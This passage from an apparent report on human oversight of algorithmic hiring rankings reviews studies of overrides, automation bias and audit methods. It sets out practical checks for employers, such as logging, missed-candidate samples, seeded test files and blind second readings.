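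The saving depends on what the screen shows for a criterion marked "not met". A reviewer can confirm "met" by reading one quotation, but confirming "not met" means checking the whole CV for evidence. This difficulty matters because suitable applicants at the bottom of a ranking are there largely due to evidence the software failed to recognise. The display for applicant 640 works only because it includes the passage that the software rejected. If it showed only "supervision: not met", the reviewer would have to read the whole file or accept the result unchecked.

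Showing examples of similar cases is another promising option. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), when the AI was wrong, people with feature-based explanations did worse than people without AI, while people who saw such examples kept their accuracy. Next to applicant 640's CV, a hiring tool could show the two or three most similar CVs that the committee has already marked, so that a reviewer can check whether they really are alike. Nobody has shown that this works for ranked applicants, and the earlier marks may contain mistakes.

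The case for quoted evidence also rests more on reasoning than on trials with recruiters. Roy and colleagues, who compared overall scores with ratings for each qualification, point out that separate ratings let a person check and combine the individual judgements. They add that reviewers need the original documents, a defined checking task and the authority to correct what they find. They still consider it an open question whether such records help people catch errors.

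On present evidence, an employer should show reviewers quoted passages for each criterion, including near misses, rather than a feature list or a written summary. Each quotation should link to its place in the CV so that a reviewer can quickly spot one that the software has invented or taken out of context.

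## When overrides make decisions better or worse

A reviewer who reads about applicant 640's four years as a "line lead" has a good reason to override her low score, because the reviewer knows that the job involved supervising people and the score doesn't reflect that. A manager who invites a low scorer because they both went to the same university is also overriding the software, and the two overrides look the same in a log of decisions.

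Suppose that software gives each applicant a yes or a no and is right 80% of the time. A manager who reverses 100 of its decisions at random will correct about 20 mistakes and create about 80, so overriding more often is not a goal in itself. Reversals improve accuracy only if more than half of the reversed decisions were wrong, which means the manager has to find cases in which the software does much worse than usual. A manager may be able to do this with information that the software lacks, but not by relying on prejudice or misplaced confidence.

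### Hiring managers who made exceptions

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) stud、ied 15 firms that introduced an online test for a low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call centre work. The test graded applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the grades but could hire whomever they preferred. With the test in place, 445 managers made about 91,000 hires.

The main outcome was how long workers stayed. This mattered to the firms because half of the workers left within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training.

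The researchers counted an exception each time a manager hired an applicant over an unhired one with a higher grade. They then divided the count by the largest number possible, because some groups of applicants allow more exceptions than others. Suppose three greens and two yellows apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. The manager has hired a yellow over two greens, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made six, so the exception rate is one third. The average rate in the study was 22%.

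Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. When the exception rate was one standard deviation higher (roughly 10 percentage points), stays were 6% to 7% shorter. The test lengthened stays by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at locations one standard deviation above the average.

In the six firms that recorded output per hour, Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that frequent exceptions brought in more productive workers, which could have been a reason for managers to accept shorter stays.

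The comparison is observational, so it assumes that managers who made many exceptions had applicants as good as other managers did. The researchers also couldn't see job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow after every green had declined would wrongly appear to have made exceptions. But the pattern remained among groups with at least as many greens as vacancies, where this error is less likely.

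The type of job matters too. The workers studied did one simple task alone, and the managers who hired them generally didn't supervise them afterwards. The researchers suggest that a manager's judgement may be more valuable in skilled work. Their results are a good reason to distrust casual exceptions in a call centre, but they are much weaker evidence about a committee choosing a professor.

### Why an employer can't simply check the results

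An employer has trouble judging its overrides by their results because it sees results only for the people it hired. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because the hiring decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. The firm can see the mistake when a manager hires a low scorer who leaves after a month, but not when the manager rejects a high scorer who would have stayed for ten years.

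The people hired can also give a false picture of the group they came from. Suppose 100 applicants get a red grade and 20 of them would succeed if hired. A skilled interviewer hires ten, and eight succeed. The firm's records now show an 80% success rate for red-graded hires, and a manager may conclude that the test is useless, even though 80 of the 100 red-graded applicants would have failed.

Hoffman and colleagues partly addressed this problem by studying applicants whom a manager had passed over but who got a job at the same firm in a later month. They compared how long these applicants stayed with how long the people hired ahead of them stayed. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer than reds. Greens also stayed 4% longer than yellows hired ahead of them, though that estimate was imprecise. The comparison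 leaves out applicants who never got a job at the firm, but it suggests that many of the exceptions were mistakes.

### Bail judges with similar override rates

Courts have the same problem, because a defendant held in jail has no chance to miss a hearing. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) estimated what such defendants would have done if released. They used 37,855 cases in which 62 judges in a large US city decided whether to release people before trial. Software recommended release or detention, and judges overrode it in 18% of cases.

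The method has three steps:

1. For each judge, find the risk score at which the software would release the same share of defendants. A judge who is merely stricter or more lenient than the software then gets no credit or blame for that.
2. Estimate how many of the defendants below that score would miss court or be arrested again if everyone were released. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so lenient judges reveal how the people whom stricter judges detain tend to behave.
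3. Compare this estimate with the actual rate among the defendants whom the judge released.

For the second step, suppose one judge releases 80% of the defendants below a certain score, and 12% of those released offend again or miss court. Another judge releases 90%, and 14% of those released do so. Extending the line through these two rates to a judge who releases all of these defendants gives 16%, which is the estimate for the software.

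About 90% of judges did worse than the software would have done at the same release rate, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all judges did no better than they would have by choosing overrides at random. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

Without the near-random assignment, the same records would have been compatible with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the software. Few employers assign applicants to reviewers at random, so an employer that looks only at its own hires may learn nearly as little about whether overrides improve its decisions.

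The method also assumes that the line extends reliably to full release and that judges have one goal. The law there required judges to consider only the risk of missed hearings and new arrests. But a hiring manager may legitimately care about several things that a score leaves out, so doing worse on one measure would be weaker evidence of poor judgement.

The better judges overrode the software about as often as the others, and for similar defendants. They were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, and in a survey they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money. The other judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, and became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release. These differences are only suggestive, but they fit the idea that the quality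 of an override depends on whether the judge is using relevant information or responding to noise or prejudice.

### Recruiters' scores a year later

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, avoided much of the selective-labels problem by following applicants outside the hiring process. In their field experiment, led from Monash University in Australia, 1,019 applicants for US technology jobs completed recorded interviews, which a commercial AI tool and a professional recruiter scored separately. A year later, the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn, whatever their scores, and found about 80% of them.

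The table shows how much the chance of each outcome rose with a score one standard deviation higher.

| Outcome a year later | AI's score | Recruiter's score |
|---|---|---|
| New job or role | 7.2 percentage points | 3.9 percentage points |
| Employed, among those unemployed before | 7.9 points | 1.2 points, could be chance |
| Senior job title | 6.1 points | −1.2 points, could be chance |

When the researchers used both scores to predict a new job, the recruiter's score added almost nothing. Recruiters' scores for the other answers were very close to their score for the first, so they seem to have formed an impression from the first answer. Their scores also predicted less as the day went on.

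Neither score predicted well who would find a new job, and the AI's score accounted for only about 2% of the variation. Finding a job also doesn't show that someone does it well. Many large employers use the same tool, so some high scorers may have found work because it rated them highly again.

The recruiters never saw the AI's scores, so Avery and colleagues did not test overrides. A recruiter who knew the score might have overridden it only in a few cases, for a strong reason. But the recruiters and the software assessed the same answers, so the recruiters had little extra information beyond voices and, in some interviews, faces. Men made up 63% of the recruiters' top quarter and 48% of the AI's. Moving the AI's shortlist towards the recruiters' opinions would therefore have added men without any clear gain in quality.

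### Child welfare workers who noticed wrong scores

People did better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, software has helped them by rating the risk in most cases from 1 to 20. The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zero, so staff had seen incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen.

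Staff were less likely to follow the software when the score was wrong. This held even for the highest-risk cases, where staff needed a supervisor's approval to close a case without an investigation. Staff had heard the caller's account and could open the county records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit. Reviewers would be in a similar position if ranking software had lost a page of a CV that they could still read in full.

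The fault was accidental, and most of the errors were small. De-Arteaga and colleagues judged overrides against the corrected score, which can itself be wrong about a child. Their results support access to the original records, but reviewers may notice missing data more easily than a poor prediction based on complete data.

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) studied racial disparities in the same service. According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), they found that the tool's decisions alone would have been racially biased, and that workers reduced the bias by overriding mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that introducing the tool did not significantly change disparities. Both findings can be true because Cheng and colleagues compared workers with the software acting alone, while De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions before and after the software was introduced.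 A smaller gap between groups also doesn't show that decisions about individual children were more accurate, just as more balanced contacts at Jobindex didn't show that its recruiters had found better candidates.

### A randomised trial in child protection

The best evidence that people can add something to a score comes from a trial reported in *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2026). This paper is unrelated to the study of AI-run job interviews mentioned earlier, which has the same main title. The trial covered 4,681 cases in a US county where teams of about five social workers decide each morning which families to investigate. In a randomly chosen share of the cases, teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would be removed from home. They didn't have to look at it or follow it, and they consulted it in at least 73% of those decisions.

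Access to the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21%. The teams investigated about as many families as before but chose them better, without investigating more of the children with high scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score, which summarised a family's history, left them more time to consider what had changed since.

Hospital records covered children whether or not anyone had investigated them, so the trial largely avoided the selective-labels problem. Gaps in harm between groups of children also roughly halved, though this could be due to chance. Teams with the score investigated fewer low-risk Black children, but only 4% of the sample was Black.

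The trial compared teams that saw a score with teams that didn't, so it did not directly test the effect of letting people override the score. The law and practical constraints ruled out a group in which software made the decisions. Grimon and Mills instead estimated indirectly how the software would have done alone, and concluded that teams with the score probably did better. They also estimated that forcing teams to investigate every child above a fixed score would not have helped.

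There appears to be no published trial like this in hiring. An employer could run one by letting some randomly chosen managers override the ranking freely and restricting others, but it would still need a way to learn about the applicants it rejected.

The social workers had a fresh report about the child, a family history and colleagues to debate the case with. The bail judges usually decided from a written report before speaking to the defendant, and the Monash recruiters had the same interview answers as the software. The people who had more information of their own got better results, though the settings also differ in other ways.

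### Better software may get less scrutiny

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested whether the quality of software affects how hard reviewers work. In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 applications for a software job that required strong maths. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so the right answers were known. Recruiters with software knew how accurate it was. The results below are estimates from the main part of the task.

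| Accuracy of the software | Recommendations followed | Time per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| About 75% | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| About 85% | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| More than 99% | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

Recruiters with the 85% system followed it more often and spent 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75% system. They were also slightly less accurate on a ten-point scale that took their confidence into account, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance. When decisions were scored simply as right or wrong, the gap was one percentage point and could easily be due to chance.

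The table suggests that recruiters overrode accurate software too often. Those using the 85% system would have been right about 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation, but they were right only 74% of the time. Even recruiters who knew that their software was almost never wrong departed from it in about 15% of cases, and nearly every departure was a mistake. Dell'Acqua draws a different conclusion, that an employer may sometimes get better results from worse software. Recruiters did pay less attention when they used the better imperfect system, but they would have done better by overriding it less.

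In the theory behind the experiment, a reviewer can either accept the software's verdict or pay to find out the truth. Suppose that checking costs a fifth of what a correct decision is worth. If the software leaves the reviewer 75% sure, checking removes a 25% chance of error and is worth the cost. If better software leaves the reviewer 85% sure, checking removes only a 15% chance of error, so the reviewer accepts the verdict and accuracy falls from 100% to 85%.

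This assumes that checking always reveals the truth. The recruiters without software were wrong 28% of the time, so the assumption failed for them. The model also treats hiring an unsuitable person and rejecting a suitable one as equally bad, which an applicant would dispute.

### When an employer has outside information

An employer may also know something about candidates that the ranking leaves out. In *Optimal Selection Using Algorithmic Rankings with Side Information*, Donahue, Immorlica and Lucier (2025) model an employer that can interview only one candidate and can't choose someone else later. The employer has a ranking with random errors and knows which candidates already have jobs. Good candidates are more likely to have a job, but employed candidates are less likely to accept an offer. In the main version, one candidate is outstanding and the rest are equally good.

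An employer might have two candidates, only one of whom could do the work. The able candidate has a 60% chance of being employed, and the other has a 50% chance. An employed candidate is worth a third as much to the employer as an unemployed one because they will probably decline. If the ranking puts an employed candidate first and an unemployed one second, the best choice depends on how often the ranking is right. At 60%, the employer should override it and interview the second candidate, but at 75%, the employer should interview the first.

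The employer gains from the better ranking in this example, but an unemployed person loses an interview to someone who already has a job. Donahue and colleagues are describing outcomes like this, rather than a loss to the employer, when they say that greater accuracy can be worse for society. Their model also assumes that everyone is honest about having a job and that the employer knows how accurate the ranking is. Few employers know how accurate their own ranking is, which makes it hard to judge how strong a reason an override needs.

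### Who may override, and on what grounds

Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms might limit managers' discretion, for example by capping the number of exceptions. In the UK, this could conflict with the rule that a reviewer must be able to change the outcome. A manager who has used all ten permitted exceptions can't change the outcome for another low-scoring candidate, however suitable. An employer that wants meaningful human involvement should therefore let everyone who reviews candidates override the ranking, and control the quality of overrides in other ways.

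Restricting overrides to people with a good record is difficult. The bail study had about 600 cases per judge, and its estimates were still too imprecise to identify reliably which judges were good. A hiring manager who makes 20 overrides a year will not produce enough evidence. It is more practical to consider what a reviewer knows. A reviewer who has read the whole file, or has a work sample that the software didn't assess, is in a better position to override than a senior manager who has seen only the summary.

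Reviewers should justify an override with job-related evidence. A colleague can check a reason like "Led a night team of 14, which the software did not count", but not "Would fit in well". Reviewers can still give a respectable reason for a decision they made on other grounds, so written reasons are a limited safeguard.

Employers should ask reviewers for a reason whether they agree or disagree with the software, so that agreeing isn't less work. A short note that takes 15 seconds would add 4 hours 10 minutes to a review of 1,000 applications. A two-minute justification would add about 33 hours, and reviewers would probably start pasting in the same sentence. No study described here has tested this rule.

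Reviewers can face more blame for overriding a recommendation than for following it, and this difference is harder to even out than a difference in paperwork. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. One likely explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation has some protection from blame if the defendant later offends.

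More public scrutiny may just push people towards the choice that looks safer. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Rates of missed hearings and new arrests barely changed.

Supervisors can reduce this pressure by checking agreements as well as overrides, so that reviewers may be questioned about either. If reviewers override the software in 60 cases, for example, a second person could read those 60 files and another 60, chosen at random, in which the reviewer agreed. At five minutes each, this takes ten hours. The second reader can't tell which files contain an override if they see neither the score nor the first decision.

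## Checking whether the review works

Reviewers can make decisions worse even when their reasons are sensible and their override rate looks reasonable. To find out whether they do, an employer has to compare their decisions with an independent second opinion or with known answers.

### Two teams with the same override rate

Suppose software makes 1,000 yes-or-no suggestions, of which 100 are wrong. Two teams review them, and each team overrides 50.

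| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Errors corrected | 45 | 5 |
| Errors added | 5 | 45 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 60 | 140 |
| Share of wrong suggestions overridden | 45 of 100, or 45% | 5 of 100, or 5% |
| Share of right suggestions overridden | 5 of 900, or 0.6% | 45 of 900, or 5% |

The two rates in the last rows separate overrides of wrong suggestions from overrides of right ones, which the overall override rate does not. Team B overrode both at the same rate, as it would have done by picking 50 suggestions at random. Doing better than random isn't enough to reduce the number of errors. Because there are nine right suggestions for every wrong one, the override rate for wrong suggestions has to be more than nine times the rate for right ones.

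According to TechDispatch, external auditors found that Spanish police followed VioGén, which assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That figure alone doesn't show whether the officers were like Team A or Team B.

To calculate the two rates, an employer needs to know which suggestions were wrong. It can estimate this, though imperfectly, by having a second reader assess the candidates without seeing the score, the rank or the first decision. Later job performance isn't enough, because the employer sees it only for people it hired.

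Suppose this person reads all 50 of Team A's overrides and a random 100 of its 950 agreements, which takes 12 and a half hours. They confirm 45 of the overrides and find six mistakes among the agreements. At that rate, all 950 agreements would contain about 57 mistakes, so Team A caught roughly 45 of 102 wrong suggestions, or 44%.

Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for that rate is wide, from about 27% to 68%. For Team B, the same exercise would typically find ten mistakes among the 100 agreements and give an interval of about 3% to 10%. The two intervals don't overlap, so even a rough check can distinguish these teams.

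### What to log

For every file, an employer should record the candidate's score and rank, whether the reviewer could see the score, whether they opened the file, how long they spent on it, and their decision and reason. It should also record the software version, since an update can change the scores.

In its audit toolkit, *Human review*, the UK regulator asks organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) also wants them to record and analyse every override, as set out in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). A log of overrides is not enough for a ranked list, because a manager who never opens the low-scoring candidates' files won't override their rankings.

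The figures need to be separate for each score band. Suppose a manager's log for 1,000 applicants looks like this:

| Position | Opened | Median time on opened files | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 98 of 100 | 4 min 10 s | 32 |
| 101 to 200 | 41 of 100 | 1 min 30 s | 2 |
| 201 to 1,000 | 9 of 800 | 8 s | 0 |

The manager reviewed the top-ranked candidates carefully but rejected 850 others without opening their files. The employer would miss this if it looked only at the time spent on opened files, most of which came from the top 100.

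Review times are easy to misread. A file left open over lunch can look like an hour of review, so medians are safer than averages. An eight-second rejection may also be fine if the applicant lacks a licence the job legally requires.

Logs like this monitor the staff as well as the software, so reviewers should know what the employer records, who sees it and whether it affects their appraisals. If minutes per file becomes a target, some reviewers will leave files open for longer without reading more.

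### Signs that the review is failing

Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes early advice from the UK regulator that monitoring reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the software and can't show that they assessed its output. Routine agreement is one of several signs that the review may not be working, and most of these signs have more than one possible cause.

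| Sign | Likely causes | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers open almost no low-scoring files | Too little time, a default filter, or a long list | Whether the hours allotted could cover the pile |
| Rejections take seconds | A visible score, a bulk "reject" button, or a clear missing requirement | The recorded reasons, then a few of the files |
| The same reason appears again and again | Pasted text, a poor drop-down menu, or a shortfall many applicants share | Whether the reason is true of ten random files |
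| Reviewers reject high scorers but never choose low ones | Unread files, or fear of blame for backing a low scorer | How many low-scoring files they opened |
| Reviewers choose low scorers but never reject high ones | Favouritism, or scores that are too strict | Whether the reasons cite evidence in the file |
| Reviewers almost never disagree with the software | Good software, or reviewers who don't check it | Files with deliberately wrong scores |

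Overrides in only one direction are easy to miss because the total number of overrides can look normal. In the example log, the manager turned down 68 of the top 100 candidates but chose only two ranked below the top 100.

### Checks by demographic group

Mondaq's *UK Data Regulator Calls for Review of Automated Recruitment* reports that the ICO expects employers using automated decisions in recruitment to test regularly for bias and review it monthly. Employers should compare groups at each stage, because comparing only who got an interview won't show where a gap comes from.

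Suppose 400 women and 600 men apply. The software puts 30 women and 70 men in the top 100, and the reviewers, who read only those files, choose 10 women and 25 men.

| Stage | Women | Men | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the top 100 | 7.5% | 11.7% | 0.64 |
| Chosen from the top 100 | 33.3% | 35.7% | 0.93 |
| Chosen, out of all applicants | 2.5% | 4.2% | 0.60 |

The reviewers treated the women and men they saw almost equally. An employer that checked only their decisions would miss that the ranking had already produced most of the gap between women and men, and that the reviewers had done nothing to correct it. The figures don't show whether the ranking was unfair, since the women and men may have had different qualifications. Reading a sample of low-scoring files from each group would help the employer find out.

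The employer should also compare opening rates, reading times and the two override rates between demographic groups. For example, reviewers might correct wrongly low scores for men more often than for women, and the overall rates would not reveal it. A single vacancy will often provide too little data to rule out chance, so it makes sense to combine several months of data from similar jobs. Applicants can give their demographic information on a voluntary form that reviewers never see.

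### The missed-candidate sample

A missed-candidate sample is a random sample from the low-scoring group. Someone reads the sample in full to estimate how many suitable people the group contains. The method comes from lawsuits, where lawyers call it an elusion test.

In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc* (2018), a case about drug prices, the two sides had agreed to search for relevant documents by keyword. The plaintiffs also wanted a random sample of the "null set", the documents the search had left out. The defendants objected that this would be expensive and proposed talking again if documents seemed to be missing. The judge ordered the sample, noting that the defendants had offered no evidence of the burden (e-Discovery Team, *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)*, 2018). The defendants also had to hand over any relevant documents found in the sample. *Order on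 ESI and Document Production* (2020), from another case, includes a similar check.

The arithmetic works the same way for job applicants. In the 1,000-applicant example, suppose someone reads 100 of the lower 900 files and finds two suitable people. If *N* is the size of the pile, *n* the size of the sample and *k* the number of suitable people in it, then

estimated number missed = *N* × *k* ÷ *n* = 900 × 2 ÷ 100 = 18.

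The true number in the example is 15, so this is a good estimate, but the employer can't know that. A 95% interval shows which other numbers would fit the result. Its upper end is the share of suitable people, *p*, at which a sample of 100 would have only a 2.5% chance of containing two or fewer:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ + 100*p*(1 − *p*)⁹⁹ + 4,950*p*²(1 − *p*)⁹⁸ = 0.025.

This gives a *p* of 7.0%, or 63 people. The lower end is the share at which there would be only a 2.5% chance of finding two or more, which is 0.24%, or two people. (In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.975, *k* + 1, *n* − *k*) gives the upper share and BETA.INV(0.025, *k*, *n* − *k* + 1) the lower one.)

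Reviewers found 35 suitable people in the top 100. If they missed 18, their recall was 66%, but it could have been anything from 36% to 95%.

Finding nobody is less reassuring than it sounds. The chance of an empty sample is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

For 100 files this is just under 3%, so there could still be about 27 suitable people among the 900. Both formulas are meant for very large piles, so the exact limit for a pile of 900 is slightly lower, at 25.

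The number of files reviewers need to read depends on what they want to find out. Reading a hundred of the lower 900 is enough to detect a useless ranking. If 5% of those 900 were suitable, as in the whole pool, the chance of finding no one suitable in the hundred would be 0.6%. To show with 95% confidence that the ranking has missed no more than nine suitable people, reviewers would have to read about 300 files, which takes 25 hours, and find no one suitable. If the ranking has missed around 15, estimating that number to within nine either way takes about 370 files, or 31 hours.

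Few employers will spend that long on one vacancy. An employer that hires often could read 50 low-scoring files in each of six similar rounds and combine the results. The combined result would be an average for the six rounds, so it would be misleading if the software or the kind of job changed between them.

### Why a low miss rate can mislead

In *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (2020), Grossman and Cormack warn that the share of relevant items in a rejected pile is uninformative on its own. If 1% of an archive is relevant and a reviewer rejects everything, only 1% of the rejected documents are relevant, which looks excellent even though the reviewer found nothing. In the hiring example, only 2% of the rejected candidates were suitable, but the review missed 18 suitable candidates and found 35.

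That comparison is fair only if the same standard applies to both groups. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the rejected pile can overstate recall. Suppose the person who reads the sample also rereads the 35 chosen applicants and considers only 28 suitable. Recall is then 28 out of 46, or 61%. It would be lower still if reviewers had rejected any suitable applicants in the top 100.

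Grossman and Cormack therefore recommend three samples: 400 documents the reviewers accepted, 400 they rejected, and 1,600 that the software excluded before anyone read them. An expert reads all 2,400 in shuffled order without knowing which group each came from. If none of the 1,600 is relevant, at most 0.23% of the excluded documents are, with 95% confidence. (They use a two-sided interval, so their limit is a little higher than the formula above would give.)

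The sizes suit archives with hundreds of thousands of documents, but an employer can copy the shuffling at any scale. In *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024) build blind judgements into the review itself, because lawyers often use the same decisions to train the software, decide when to stop and test the result. If an employer's ranking learns from reviewers' marks, as the CV Priority Sorter does, the employer should not also use those marks to test it.

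In *City of Rockford*, the sample came after the lawyers had handed over their documents. TechDispatch warns that sample checks made after a decision may come too late for the people affected. An employer can avoid this by reading the sample before it sends any rejections. The two suitable people it finds can then still get an interview, although the other 16 or so remain unread.

### Files with known answers

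To test the reviewer, rather than the ranking as a missed-candidate sample does, the employer can place a seeded test case among the real files. This is a file with a known answer or a deliberately wrong score.

Airports have used the method for years. Software adds an image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-rays of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who spots something presses a button and learns immediately whether it was a test. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million such tests on 728 screeners at a European airport. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security.

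Screeners who did better on the added images also did better in the covert tests, so the method measures a real skill. But they detected a larger share of the added images than of the real items, so scores on seeded cases can overstate how well reviewers do on real ones. Screeners may also have learned to recognise some images, and the airport replaced at least a tenth of them every year.

Each screener had to be tested on about 100 images before 70% of the differences in screeners' scores reflected real differences between them rather than luck. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 80% if the results have consequences such as compulsory retraining, and reaching 80% took between 159 and 324 images per screener.

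Hiring managers will never see that many. If 3% of files were seeded, a manager would have to read more than 3,300 files to see 100 seeded ones, which would take about 280 hours. An employer should therefore use seeded files to test its process, not to grade individuals. Suppose it gives 20 suitable files false low scores, spreads them across all of its managers, and the managers choose eight. Their rate for catching such errors is 40%, with an interval of 19% to 64%. That is imprecise, but it would rule out that managers nearly always catch these errors. Reading the 20 files takes 1 hour 40 minutes, plus the time to prepare them.

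The employer also needs seeded files with correct scores, because otherwise a manager who overrides every score would get a perfect result. Airports have this problem too, and Buser and colleagues could not measure false alarms.

Old applications, used with permission and with personal details changed, will probably look more natural than invented ones. The false scores should go only on these test files, which must not take anyone's interview place. The EDPS checklist likewise recommends inserting anomalies only when this doesn't affect individuals or harm the operators' performance.

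Reviewers should know that test files exist, roughly how many there are and how the employer will use the results, but not which files are tests. Airport screeners likewise know that they are tested. Afterwards, reviewers should see what they caught and missed, because in most hiring they never find out whether an override was right.

### A second reader and a reversed order

Blind duplicate review, the kind of second reading that distinguished Team A from Team B, also detects inconsistent standards and can show whether scores are influencing the first reviewer. It requires a second full reading of each file.

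Disagreement between reviewers needs to be compared with a baseline, because even careful reviewers often disagree. Grossman and Cormack expect a competent reviewer to find at most about 70% of the documents that another expert would call relevant. In a 2011 study of theirs, human reviewers found between 25% and 80%. They suggest having two equally qualified teams read the sample independently, using one team's decisions as the reference and the other's as a control, though they knew of nobody who had done this.

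An employer could have two blind readers review 60 files, which takes ten hours. If the blind readers agree with each other on 85% of the files and the original reviewer agrees with them about as often, there is no sign of a special problem. If the original reviewer agrees with them on only 65% and usually sides with the software when they differ, the scores are probably swaying the decisions. Reviewers should know in advance that colleagues will reread some of their files.

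Reversing the order of the files tests for position bias. Two reviewers read the same 100 files with the scores hidden, one starting from the top of the ranking and the other from the bottom. Suppose the first reviewer chooses eight of the 50 lower-ranked applicants and the second, who read them first, chooses 14. Position may explain the difference, but so could chance or one reviewer being stricter. The reviewers should swap directions for the next batch, and the employer should combine several batches before drawing a conclusion. Each batch adds 8 hours 20 minutes of reading. The reviewers need to know that the orders may differ, and someone should review again any applicant whom only one of them chose.

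### Testing reviewers before the system goes live

All of these checks could also take place before a system affects anyone. While the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, a researcher argued in The Parliament Magazine that it should require randomised trials of human oversight for high-risk systems. The researcher also argued that if reviewers could not prevent a system's biases in the trial, nobody should use it in the form tested. In the researcher's own experiment, people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

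Article 14 of the Act, as adopted, requires no such trial. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists and experiments, the two main ways to test for compliance. A checklist is cheap, but an organisation can tick every box without having effective oversight. An experiment, in which reviewers use the system for a while and researchers count the errors they catch, provides real evidence. But it needs specialist staff, the results may not apply elsewhere, and nobody has settled how often to repeat it. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when the checklist result is unclear.

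One of the guiding questions for recruitment systems in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) is whether the design ensures that a human remains in control of individual decisions. An employer might honestly answer yes even if its manager leaves most files unread, so written questions like this are not enough to check whether the review works.

An experiment can also separate the software's influence from ordinary mistakes. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans both with and without AI. The researchers attributed 45.5% of the errors made with AI to automation bias.

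An employer can run a small version before launch. Two experienced people judge 40 old files without seeing scores, and the employer then gives ten of the files wrong scores and the rest right ones. Six other reviewers each read all 40, which takes 20 hours in total and produces 60 decisions on wrong scores and 180 on right ones. The decisions aren't fully independent, because the same files and people recur, but they give the employer a first estimate of both override rates.

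### The checks in order

In its toolkit, the ICO asks organisations to document their sampling method, sample size and acceptable error rates in the test plan. Setting the limits in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result. The triggers below are reasonable but untested starting points.

| When | What to do | What should lead to a change |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch and after major software updates | Test reviewers on old files, some with false scores | They override wrong scores no more often than right ones |
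| For every file | Log the score, position, opening, time, decision and reason | Entries are missing for whole groups of applicants |
| Weekly during a hiring round | Compare opening rates and times by score band | Reviewers reject unopened files that they were supposed to read |
| Before sending rejections | Read a missed-candidate sample | It contains an outstanding applicant, or more suitable ones than the limit allows |
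| After each round | Have a blind reader check overrides and agreements | Overrides add more errors than they correct |
| Monthly | Compare groups at each stage | A gap persists over several months |
| Twice a year | Use seeded files and reversed orders | Reviewers miss most of the false low scores, or a file's position affects its chances |

The trigger about an outstanding applicant comes from legal practice. e-Discovery Team treats a search as failed if the sample contains even one highly relevant document, and the search must then resume. In hiring, the equivalent is to read further down the list before rejecting anyone.

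The right response depends on which check failed. If the sample shows too many missed candidates, reviewers need to read further down the list or the employer needs to change the ranking. If reviewers fail to notice false scores, the employer can hide the scores until they have made a first judgement, or give them more time. If the software needs constant correction, adding reviewers won't solve the problem, and the EDPS advises against putting such a system into use until it has been fixed.

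The 100 files in the missed-candidate sample can also count towards the blind check of agreements, because reviewers who reject low scorers are agreeing with the software. With another 50 files for the overrides and 20 seeded files, the checks take about 14 hours, compared with 83 hours to read every file and 8 hours 20 minutes to read the top 100. A small employer could keep the log and the weekly comparison for every vacancy and spread the other checks over a year.
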